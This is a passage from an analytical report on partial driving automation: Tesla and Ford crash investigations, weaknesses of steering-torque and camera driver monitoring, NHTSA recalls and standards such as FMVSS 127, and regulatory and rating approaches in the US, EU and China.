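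Ford's 2019 study of its own system, on Highway 101 in California, included a simulated event in which drivers had to take the wheel. Ten percent of them did not respond to the first prompts. Ford says that nearly all participants in its pre-launch tests understood the critical parts of the system after a single drive, and that it has found no signs of confusion in customer feedback or in its research since the launch. But drivers who understand a prompt when asked about it afterwards may still fail to notice it while driving.

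Drivers can also fail to notice that the system is off. In *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience in a Tesla*, a study on real roads, some drivers believed that Autopilot was on when it wasn't, including at critical moments. One drove through a winding stretch before finding out. The study cites earlier research that attributed this kind of mistake to a lack of noticeable audio warnings, and suggests that passengers added to the distraction.

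A crash outside Toledo, Ohio, may have involved similar confusion. A Ford pickup hit a guardrail on an exit ramp and rolled over, and the driver blamed a cruise-control malfunction. His wife, a Ford engineer who was in the passenger seat, told the company that he had tried to turn BlueCruise off and couldn't. Ford said the truck's data showed that neither BlueCruise nor cruise control was active in the last 20 seconds before the crash, and that the accelerator was fully pressed.

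## Steering-wheel checks and the Tesla investigations

A car cannot measure whether its driver has understood the road ahead, so for years Tesla's Autopilot instead checked whether the driver was applying force to the steering wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) lists Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo models that used the same signal. But much of the public evidence about how this check fails comes from investigations of Tesla crashes.

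### What a torque sensor measures

A sensor in the steering system measures the torque, or turning effect, applied to the wheel, and the software treats a small torque as a sign that the driver has a hand on it. A hand resting on one side of the wheel with the weight of half a kilogram, 19 centimetres from the centre, produces about 0.9 newton metres, as would any other half-kilogram weight in the same place. In 2018, NHTSA told the seller of Autopilot Buddy, a magnetic weight that silenced Tesla's reminders to hold the wheel, to stop selling it.

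The sensor can also fail to detect hands that are on the wheel. When two hands rest equally on opposite sides, their forces cancel out, so a careful driver may get a reminder and learn to give the wheel a slight tug. In the Tesla described in the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), pressing any button on the steering wheel also reset the timer. Drivers can do either without looking up, and may do so out of habit after a few weeks.

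Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with a lane-keeping feature called Autosteer. It warns the driver to pay attention only after the driver has applied no torque to the steering wheel for some time. Tesla shortened that time in September 2016, after a fatal crash near Williston, Florida.

| | Version 7.1, at the time of the Williston crash | Version 8, on roads Tesla preferred for Autopilot |
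|---|---|---|
| First message above 45 mph | After 1 to 5 minutes | After 2 minutes, or 3 behind another vehicle |
| First message at 45 mph or less | None, except on some curves | After 10 minutes; none below 8 mph |
| Repeated warnings | Driver could restart the sequence indefinitely | After three, no Autosteer for an hour or until the car restarted |

By March 2018, a driver following another car on a divided highway still had three minutes before the first message. If the driver ignored it, a chime sounded 15 seconds later and another 10 seconds after that. Five seconds later, the car sounded a continuous chime, turned on its hazard lights and slowed to a stop in its lane. At 75 mph, it would have covered more than four miles before it began to slow.

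### Williston, 2016

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under the side of a semitrailer at 74 mph, killing the Tesla's driver. The truck was turning left across the highway in clear daylight. Tesla had not designed the car to identify crossing traffic, and the car did not identify the truck. The cruise control did not slow the car, no collision warning sounded and the emergency braking did not activate. None of the carmakers that NHTSA contacted had designed their emergency braking for crossing traffic at that time, and NHTSA found no defect in Tesla's.

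The steering-wheel check achieved little, according to the car's data. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, during which the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. It also displayed seven messages telling him to hold the wheel, six of which escalated to a chime. Each time the car detected his hands, it had just warned him, so he seems to have been responding to the reminders and then letting go.

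The Tesla driver had at least ten seconds to see the truck and act, but he did not brake or steer. Investigators found no evidence that he was using a phone or laptop, although damage made the results for his phone and one laptop inconclusive. They could not establish why he was inattentive. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting him disengage from driving for a prolonged period. It also called steering-wheel torque "a poor surrogate means" of judging engagement, because driving is mainly visual and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

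### Culver City and Mountain View, 2018

On January 22, 2018, a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck parked at the scene of an earlier crash on a freeway in Culver City, California. After the vehicle ahead of it changed lanes, the Tesla sped up towards the fire truck to reach its set speed. A collision warning sounded about half a second before impact. The car had not detected the driver's hands on the steering wheel for more than three and a half minutes. Nobody was hurt, because the Tesla was going only about 31 mph.

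Two months later, on March 23, a Model X on Autopilot was following another car on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. About 5.9 seconds before the crash, Autosteer began steering left, out of the lane into the triangle of pavement that separates the highway from an exit. Two seconds later, the Tesla no longer detected a car ahead and began to accelerate from 62 mph towards its set speed of 75. It hit the crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph, and the driver died in hospital. The NTSB found that he would most likely have survived if California's agencies had repaired the cushion, which had been damaged in a crash 11 days earlier.

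The car gave no alert when it left the lane. Tesla had not designed the collision warning or the emergency braking to detect a crash cushion, and neither activated. In the last 19 minutes of the trip, the driver got two messages about his hands, one of which escalated to a chime. But the timer for those messages ran for three minutes, about 30 times as long as the car took to steer out of its lane and crash.

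A game was open on the driver's phone when he crashed, and the phone's data use over the previous 11 minutes was consistent with online play. The logs can't show whether he was holding the phone. The car had detected torque on the wheel for about two-thirds of the time Autopilot was on. By Tesla's measure, he was far more engaged than the driver in Williston, but he still failed to notice the danger.

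He also knew about this fault, but that evidently helped him only when he was paying attention. He had told family and a friend that Autopilot steered towards the barrier there, and the car's data show two similar events, probably at the same place, in the month before the crash. Both times, his hands were on the wheel and he corrected the steering within two seconds.

### Delray Beach, 2019

On March 1, 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under a semitrailer crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver died. As in Williston nearly three years earlier, the car did not respond to a truck across its path, and neither a collision warning nor emergency braking activated. The driver had turned on Autopilot about ten seconds before the impact, and the car did not detect his hands on the wheel during roughly the last eight, so a timer that allowed minutes without steering torque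 could not have warned him in time.

### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after a series of crashes, including the one in Culver City, in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles. It expanded the investigation in June 2022 as EA22-002. By then it had analysed 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles (NHTSA, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes*, 2022). Where video existed, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds. Collision warnings activated in most of the crashes, but only just before impact. Autopilot disengaged an average of less than a second before impact.

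Detailed data existed for 11 of these crashes. The cars recorded that all 11 drivers had their hands on the wheel before impact, yet none took evasive action between two and five seconds beforehand. Only two had received an attention warning in the five minutes before impact, so by Tesla's test, most were doing what the car required.

The full investigation covered 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excludes 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. It sorts the other 467 into three groups.

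- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, and 14 people died.
- In 145, the Tesla lost grip, for instance on a wet road, and left its lane.
- In 111, the driver seems to have switched off Autosteer by accident while the cruise control stayed on.

To satisfy the steering-wheel check, a driver had to turn the wheel lightly, but turning it harder switched off Autosteer. NHTSA closely studied 55 crashes from the last group. In 43 of them, the driver overrode Autosteer less than five seconds before the crash.

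NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in the 109 frontal crashes for which investigators could estimate this.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

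In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react, about the time needed to stop from 70 mph. Many of the other drivers could have slowed down or perhaps steered around the hazard.

In a sample of 135 incidents, 82 percent of the drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Drivers who braked early usually avoided a crash and so did not enter the sample, which makes this figure less informative and means the investigation can't show how often Autopilot users miss hazards. But it does show that the check let inattentive drivers through, since drivers crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria".

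NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA argued that this could discourage people from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" could lead them to trust the system too much. It concluded that Tesla had combined a weak check on drivers with a system that did much of the driving and was easy to turn on.

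### The 2023 recall

Tesla filed recall 23V-838 on December 12, 2023, covering about two million vehicles, nearly all the Teslas on US roads. Owners did not have to visit a workshop, because Tesla sent the remedy as a software update. It had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

- Drivers could choose to turn on Autopilot with one pull of the stalk. With this setting, overriding the steering also switched off the cruise control, so the car slowed noticeably.
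- Off the highway, the car checked attention more strictly as it approached traffic lights and other controls.
- It increased monitoring just after the driver turned Autopilot on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. This took three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car had a usable cabin camera.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, attention warnings appeared in larger type and higher on the screen.

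These changes penalised inattentive drivers more heavily, but most of them did not make the car better at recognising inattention. Drivers could also still use Autopilot away from highways.

NHTSA closed EA22-002 on April 25, 2024, and the same day opened a query into whether the recall had worked. It had already identified 20 crashes in cars with the new software: nine frontal collisions, six losses of grip and five accidental overrides. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that part of the remedy was optional and easy to reverse. In NHTSA's tests, drivers could change the one-pull setting while the car was moving.

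With the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's testers found no difference between when the warnings began before and after the update. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy". The test result supports him, but only for cars with a covered camera. The 20 crashes are weaker evidence, because without the mileage nobody can tell whether crashes had become rarer. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage with and without the remedy.

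### Cabin cameras and sleeping drivers

Tesla began using a camera inside the car to check drivers' attention in 2021. Unlike a torque sensor, a camera can detect that a driver is looking at a phone, if it has a clear view of the driver's face. In 2024, Tesla stopped requiring drivers using Full Self-Driving, its more capable Level 2 system, to apply torque to the wheel regularly, as long as the camera system classified them as attentive. In December 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the latest version of Full Self-Driving would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic.

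Monitoring the driver's gaze instead of steering-wheel torque is reasonable in principle, because a driver who is watching the road gains little from tugging the wheel. But letting that driver text removes the main benefit of the camera.

In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US transportation secretary to act on misuse of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. He cited a report by NBC News, which had found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), he also asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards when something blocked the camera or the driver wore sunglasses or a hat. Some of the videos could be staged, and 43 videos can't show how common the problem is. But if even a few are genuine, Tesla's check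 on the driver failed to wake those people or stop the car before someone filmed them.

### When the car's own cameras can't see

Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating how Full Self-Driving performs in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In these conditions, a timely alert that the cameras are impaired would help the driver even if the car has not detected a hazard.

In the crashes NHTSA examined, the system failed to detect poor visibility and gave no alert until just before impact, according to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. In several crashes, it also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. An attentive driver could have seen the glare or fog but had no sign that it was impairing the system.

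The investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes. It doesn't show how often the warning fails, because drivers who get a timely warning are less likely to crash. Tesla told NHTSA that a software update would have affected about a third of the crashes. NHTSA was not convinced that updates had solved the problem, and in March 2026 it moved the investigation to a more advanced stage.

### Tesla's defence

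Tesla says the driver is responsible. It says both systems require a "fully attentive" driver with hands on the wheel, and the manual for the Model X in the Mountain View crash contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limits. NHTSA wrote that its work on EA22-002 aligned with Tesla's conclusion in the recall notice that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". But Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reports that Tesla said in the same notice that it disagreed with the agency's findings.

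In its 2022 summary, NHTSA argued that a system can be defective even when the driver misuses it, particularly if the design makes the misuse foreseeable. This does not excuse someone who plays a game at 65 mph, but it is the better argument for a system that depends on supervision, because Tesla chose how to check that drivers were supervising.

A federal jury in Miami divided the responsibility in a similar way in August 2025. In 2019, a Model S on Autopilot had run through a T-intersection in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The jury assigned him two-thirds of the responsibility and Tesla one-third. It ordered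 Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal.

Tesla also cites its own crash statistics. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash for every 7.08 million miles driven with Autopilot and one for every 1.29 million miles that Tesla owners drove without it. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that Autopilot made crashes more than five times rarer.

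The main problem is that people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Suppose that Autopilot has no effect on safety, and that Teslas crash once every 5 million miles on highways and once every million miles elsewhere. If 95 percent of Autopilot miles but only 30 percent of other miles are on highways, the cars will crash once every 4.2 million miles with Autopilot and once every 1.3 million without it. Autopilot would then appear to make driving about three times safer. This example uses invented numbers, so it doesn't show that Autopilot has no benefit, but it does show why Tesla's comparison can't establish one.

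The statistics also leave out many crashes. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags, seat-belt tensioners or similar devices, and that only 18 percent of crashes reported to police involve an airbag. Comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes in other cars would make Teslas look more than five times safer than they are. Tesla can also miss severe crashes if the car has no mobile signal or the impact breaks its antenna.

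Comparing manufacturers' crash counts can also be unfair to Tesla, because most of the other companies NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to report crashes and so probably heard about fewer of them. NHTSA therefore based its finding on how long each hazard was visible and what the driver did, as well as on crash counts.

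## What regulators and safety raters require

When Ford built the Mach-Es that crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia, no U.S. federal standard covered their collision warning, emergency braking or driver-monitoring camera. NHTSA has since issued a standard for warning and braking, but carmakers do not have to meet it yet, and the agency still has no standard for the camera.

The rules can be sorted by what the driver needs to be warned about: a hazard ahead, their own inattention or a system that has reached its limits.

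Enforcement also differs between countries. In the United States, carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can test cars already on sale and seek recalls. In the European Union, an authority has to approve a model before anyone can sell it. Many of the EU's technical requirements are United Nations regulations, which bind only the countries that apply them and so do not bind the United States.

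### A hazard ahead

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) is the first US standard to require forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. NHTSA issued it in May 2024 for passenger cars and other light vehicles. In tests, the car must avoid hitting a stopped, slower or braking vehicle ahead at any speed up to 62 mph. It must also avoid pedestrians at up to about 45 mph. These requirements apply in the dark with low-beam headlights as well as in daylight. Between 62 and 90 mph, the car must brake automatically for a vehicle ahead, but the standard does not specify how much it must slow down.

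The standard goes well beyond the tests that safety raters used when the two Mach-Es were new.

| Test with a stopped vehicle ahead | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| NHTSA's ratings: emergency braking | 25 mph |
| NHTSA's ratings: collision warning | 45 mph |
| IIHS: emergency braking | 25 mph, raised to 43 mph in 2025 |
| Euro NCAP, the European rating programme | 50 mph |
| FMVSS 127: must avoid the collision | 62 mph |
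| FMVSS 127: must brake | 90 mph |

According to the NTSB, the Mach-E performed well in all three raters' tests. Nobody had tested it approaching a stopped car at 75 mph in the dark, so buyers could not judge from its good results how it would handle the situation in San Antonio.

FMVSS 127 would not have required the Ford in San Antonio to stop in time, because the car was going too fast. To estimate what the standard might have achieved, the NTSB assumed that the brakes would take 0.2 seconds to reach full force and would slow the car at 1 g. Under those assumptions, a car travelling at 62 mph would have to start braking 146 feet from the obstacle to avoid it. A car that started braking at the same point at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph.

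A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. Over a fixed distance, steady braking reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount, so the speed at impact is about √(74² − 62²), or 40 mph. The NTSB cites crash data in which the probability of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76 percent at 74 mph and less than 1 percent at 39 mph.

But a car travelling at 74 mph would comply with the standard even if it started braking half a second before impact, rather than 146 feet away. Braking at 1 g, it would then lose at most 11 mph. The NTSB accepts that the benefit above 62 mph is speculative. It is still reasonable to expect some benefit, because a car that can recognise a stopped vehicle in time at 62 mph is unlikely to overlook it completely at 74.

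Most carmakers must meet the automatic emergency braking standard by September 1, 2029, and small manufacturers have another year. In November 2024, NHTSA denied most of the changes that carmakers and others had requested. Its notice, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024), clarifies the requirements for the warning's sound and display and corrects one of the pedestrian tests. Litigation and a regulatory freeze under the Trump administration then left carmakers unsure when the standard would take effect and in what form (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

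On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed pushing both dates back by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The agency is taking comments for 60 days, and the 2029 date stands unless it issues a final rule changing it. NHTSA's press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound settled, and some news coverage reported the new dates as if they already applied.

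### An inattentive driver

The United States had no performance standard for driver monitoring systems when the NTSB published its report on the Ford crashes in March 2026, and there is little sign of one since. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) lists proposals on tyres and on the lighting of automated vehicles, but none on driver monitoring. The list is selective, so it doesn't rule out unannounced work by NHTSA.

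NHTSA has been doing research and presented early results at a public meeting in November 2025. It told the NTSB that it has enough expertise to write a standard by itself.

The closest thing to a federal limit on looking away from the road is in NHTSA's voluntary 2013 guidelines for the design of screens and other devices in cars. They recommended that a task should not require a driver to look away for more than two seconds at a time. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the navigation screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds. Each glance was within the recommended limit, but together they left him one second to look at the road. A useful standard for driver monitoring would have to count the total time a driver looks away across several glances.

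The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 gave the Department of Transportation until November 2024 to issue a final rule requiring technology to prevent impaired driving in all new passenger vehicles. This might include a camera that recognises signs of impairment, which would have been relevant in Philadelphia, where the Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol. NHTSA asked for comments in January 2024 and received more than 18,000, but it missed the deadline. It planned to finish analysing the comments by November 2026 and published no date for a proposed rule.

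The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026. The car must monitor where the driver is looking and warn them when it detects distraction. The requirement applies during manual driving as well as partial automation, so a carmaker can't avoid it by leaving out automated steering.

UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, requires driver assistance systems that steer and control speed to check that the driver is engaged. If the driver does not respond to warnings, the system must escalate them. If the driver still does nothing, it must stop the car.

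China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for "combined driver assistance", its term for Level 2, in September 2025 and planned to bring it into force from 2027. The draft would require cars to check both the driver's hands and eyes.

### A system that reaches its limits

Regulation 171 requires a Level 2 system to inform the driver when it detects that it has reached one of its limits, for instance when lane markings disappear. This requirement cannot help when the system fails without detecting a problem, as in Philadelphia, where the Ford's camera never identified the stopped cars as a threat. For such failures, regulators have to rely on better detection or on keeping the driver's eyes on the road.

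UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It came into force in 2021 and at first limited them to 60 km/h (37 mph), which in practice meant traffic jams. Later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h (81 mph). The system must ask the driver to take over (a "transition demand") when it is about to leave the conditions it can handle or when it detects a failure. It must also check that the driver is available to do so.

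If the person does not respond to the transition demand, the car must perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre", slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this, unless the danger is more urgent. The Level 3 user therefore gets a prompt, time to respond and an automatic stop if they don't. A Level 2 driver who fails to notice a stopped car may get none of these, even in a car that complies with Regulation 171.

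The United States has no equivalent for Level 2. The Department of Transportation has published four versions of its automated vehicle policy, all of which cover only Level 3 and above. Carmakers therefore decide for themselves where and how fast their systems will run. Ford restricts hands-free driving to mapped highways and speeds up to 80 mph, which the NTSB regards as a good safeguard. But the hands-on version of its BlueCruise system works on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 mph. That is more than 20 mph above the highest speed at which FMVSS 127 will require emergency braking to work.

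NHTSA's November 2026 proposal includes test procedures to verify that a car can detect a malfunction in its emergency braking and alert the driver. These tests would cover a broken sensor, but not a working sensor that fails to detect another car at night.

### Crash reports and missing data

NHTSA learns about many of these failures through its Standing General Order, which has required companies to report certain crashes since July 2021. For Level 2, a crash counts if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and one of five things happened:

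- someone died;
- someone went to hospital;
- the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an airbag deployed;
- a vehicle had to be towed away.

Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes. Since June 2025, they have had five days for all of them.

The time limit runs from when the company learns of the crash, which might be long after it happens. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitor, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted it. Ford's cars send it data, but it did not design the programmes that collect this data to report crashes, and the data do not show whether the airbags have deployed.

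Tesla collects far more data from its cars than other carmakers do, so it reports far more crashes. By December 2025, it had reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes, about 85 percent of the total. The next-highest carmaker had reported 99, and nine had reported fewer than ten each. Tesla learned of 83 percent of its crashes from data its cars had transmitted.

These counts can't show that Teslas crash more often. Level 2 is common in other makes too. A study of nine other carmakers, which together sell about 80 percent of US passenger vehicles, found that 54 percent of their model-year 2023 vehicles had lane centring. Differences in how the systems perform may explain part of the gap in crash counts, but the NTSB thinks the gap is too large for them to explain all of it. It concluded that NHTSA's database probably misses many Level 2 crashes. A carmaker that knows less about its customers' crashes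 can therefore look safer.

Investigators may lack the facts they need even when a crash is reported. Federal rules do not require event data recorders, which store speed and braking before a crash, to record whether partial automation was on or what warnings it gave. The investigators depended on data that Ford had chosen to record, and on Ford's help to read it. In San Antonio, the module that records requests for a collision warning saved nothing about the crash. Even a complete record would have shown only whether the software requested a warning, not whether the driver got one.

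NHTSA planned to consider adding automation data to these rules, but dropped the plan in 2025. In December 2024, it had extended the required recording time from 5 seconds to 20. NHTSA (2025) then proposed phasing in that change between September 2028 and September 2031. The longer recording would help investigators see how a driver behaved before a crash, but would not show what the automation was doing. The European Union already requires new cars to record the status of their safety systems.

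### What the NTSB has asked for since 2017

The NTSB investigates crashes and makes recommendations, but it cannot force anyone to follow them. It has asked for better driver monitoring and better data since its investigation of the 2016 Tesla crash in Williston.

| Year | Addressed to | Request | Status after the March 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Carmakers using steering torque alone | Find a more effective way to check that drivers are engaged | Open: acceptable response from five, unacceptable from one |
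| 2017 | Department of Transportation and NHTSA | Define the crash data needed, and require cars to record it and makers to report it | Closed as unacceptable |
| 2020 | NHTSA | Develop a driver monitoring standard with SAE International, then require it | Closed as acceptable, and replaced |
| 2020 | SAE International | Help develop that standard | Closed with no response received |
| 2022 | NHTSA | Require new cars to detect alcohol impairment | Repeated in 2026 |

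The NTSB rated NHTSA's response to the 2020 requests "Acceptable" because the agency was continuing its research, even though that research had not led to a standard.

In letters to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford, the NTSB (2026) made six new recommendations. It no longer asks NHTSA to wait for SAE International. It wants NHTSA to require monitoring systems that warn drivers about repeated short glances away from the road and distinguish drivers who are watching the road from those looking at a phone held in their line of sight to it. Warnings would have to engage more than one sense, for example with sound as well as a visual display, and come soon enough to limit how long drivers look away.

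The NTSB also asked NHTSA to require that cars notify their maker of any crash the Standing General Order covers, and that they record the status of their automation and the alerts they gave. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds that reflect what the systems can handle.

It asked Ford to improve its driver monitoring in the same ways, to make BlueCruise work only when emergency braking is on, and to limit how far above the speed limit drivers can set it. The system that adjusts speed to the posted limit let drivers choose up to 20 mph over that limit, and drivers could use BlueCruise without that system.

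The letters are dated April 14, 2026, and ask for a reply within 90 days, by July 13. NHTSA's public actions since then have not included the driver monitoring requirement that the NTSB wanted. NHTSA has also proposed delaying FMVSS 127, a standard the NTSB had welcomed.

### What ratings add

Safety ratings have no legal force, but carmakers care about them because buyers do, so Euro NCAP can require more than the law does. To get Euro NCAP's top rating, a car must have a system that tracks the driver's eyes and warns about repeated short glances away from the road as well as long ones. Euro NCAP also tests whether the car notices a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The driver in Philadelphia was probably holding her phone there before the crash, while the Ford rated her gaze as on the road.

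Since 2024, it has also tested adaptive cruise control, and its current tests include approaching a stationary vehicle at up to about 81 mph. Ford's rule of ignoring stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph would be a disadvantage in such a test. No US rating programme assesses this.

IIHS began rating the safeguards on partial automation in 2024. Its testers check whether the car can track a driver's eyes and head, whether it detects an object like a phone in the driver's hand, and whether someone can fool it by hanging a weight on the steering wheel. In the first round, IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good.

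The NTSB notes that IIHS and Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organisation, both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other systems. However, IIHS rated most systems poor, so a favourable comparison means little. The two organisations also disagreed about some of the same vehicles, which could confuse a buyer who consulted both. The NTSB takes this as evidence that the industry needs an authoritative view of what makes a Level 2 system safe.

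NHTSA's five-star ratings do not cover driver monitoring. In her *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, Homendy complained that a car can earn five stars with no collision-prevention technology. NHTSA had planned to add four technologies to the programme from model year 2026, including lane-keeping assistance and emergency braking for pedestrians. It postponed them to 2027 after carmakers asked for more time to redesign their vehicles, according to CBT News' *NHTSA delays 5-star safety ratings, new crash prevention rules until 2027*. The four do not include driver monitoring, which NHTSA put on a longer-term list in 2022. The NTSB replied that such technologies "are far from novel".

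### The dispute over mandates

NHTSA's main argument for delaying FMVSS 127 is that the technology is not ready. NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests of model-year 2025 vehicles, emergency braking had trouble avoiding collisions consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency also worries about unexpected braking and has asked for data on false alarms.

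The notice also gives a commercial reason. Carmakers make engineering decisions years before a car goes on sale. NHTSA fears that some models would not meet the standard in 2029, so makers could not legally sell them, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*.

Safety groups find this unconvincing. Carrier Management (2024) reported that IIHS president David Harkey welcomed the standard when NHTSA issued it but called the wait until 2029 unnecessary. In its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety points out that carmakers had more than five years to prepare and that about 90 percent of new cars already have some form of emergency braking. The group also finds it odd that the government is speeding up the deployment of self-driving vehicles, which depend on automatic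 braking, while giving carmakers more time to meet the braking standard in ordinary cars.

The 90 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Mach-Es in San Antonio and Philadelphia had emergency braking too. These systems need to be able to avoid a stopped car at 62 mph at night, and NHTSA's tests suggest that many can't yet do so reliably. But that is also an argument for the standard, because there would be less need to require this performance if carmakers had already reached it on their own. A delay is easier to justify if NHTSA publishes the test results and shows that carmakers need two more years, and harder to justify if NHTSA also weakens the requirements.

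The NTSB argues for minimum standards for more than emergency braking. Homendy argues that the government should set performance standards for safety technology, test it, and put the results on the window sticker. She says that carmakers currently "create and test to their own standards" and that many buyers don't know how much the results differ. She drives a Level 2 car and uses its adaptive cruise control, but avoids the lane centring because she knows she would get distracted.

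The NTSB also doubts that flexibility on Level 2 improves safety much. According to Homendy, IIHS found that rear-end crashes fell by 50 percent in vehicles with both collision warning and emergency braking. But when IIHS compared vehicles that had partial automation with similar ones that had only crash avoidance features, it found no further reduction in crash rates. That study covered Nissans from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, so newer systems might do better. Still, if the main benefit of partial automation is convenience, there is less reason to tolerate weak safeguards while it matures.

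A better argument for flexibility than cost or timing is that regulators can lock in a bad idea. If NHTSA had written a driver monitoring standard in 2016, it might well have required measuring steering-wheel torque, then the industry's usual method, which turned out to work poorly. Carmakers would have had less reason to try cameras.

A standard can avoid this by specifying what the car must detect and letting the maker choose the sensor. The NTSB's 2026 recommendation takes this approach. It does not mention cameras, but a system that measured only steering torque could not meet it.

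## Design changes that reduce dependence on the driver

Better driver monitoring makes drivers more likely to watch the road, but the car still depends on them to do so. Carmakers can also redesign the system so that less goes wrong when drivers aren't watching. Most of these changes make partial automation less convenient, but the inconvenience is easier to accept if partial automation adds little safety beyond what emergency braking already provides.

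### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) is the study of Nissans and BMWs that Homendy cited. Jessica Cicchino matched the equipment on individual cars with police crash reports from 17 states and mileage estimates from odometer readings. She counted only crashes that partial automation might prevent, which were those where the car hit the rear of the vehicle ahead or left its lane unintentionally. She adjusted for state, model year and the driver's age and gender, and for the BMWs she also adjusted for model and headlight features. She left out BMW rear-end crashes because BMW fitted better emergency braking to cars that had adaptive cruise control.

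The table compares cars that had partial automation with cars that had only the matching crash avoidance feature, either emergency braking or lane departure prevention. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | Highways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end crashes | 26% lower (45% lower to no difference) | 43% lower (59% to 20% lower) |
| Nissan, lane departures | 25% lower (44% lower to no difference) | 31% lower (49% to 7% lower) |
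| BMW, lane departures | 11% lower (32% lower to 17% higher) | No significant difference |

The Nissans with partial automation crashed less on highways, but their advantage was even larger on slow roads, where drivers rarely use the system. So something else about these cars or their owners probably explains at least part of the difference. Better headlights are one possibility, since the gap in lane departures was wider after dark. Cicchino found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

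The slow-road comparison is an imperfect check because she could not separate mileage by road type. Suppose that owners with partial automation drive 40 percent of their miles on highways, other owners drive 30 percent, and both groups are equally safe on each type of road. Per mile driven overall, the first group would have a third more highway crashes and 14 percent fewer crashes elsewhere. An imbalance like this could hide a real benefit on highways and make partial automation appear to reduce crashes on slow roads when it doesn't.

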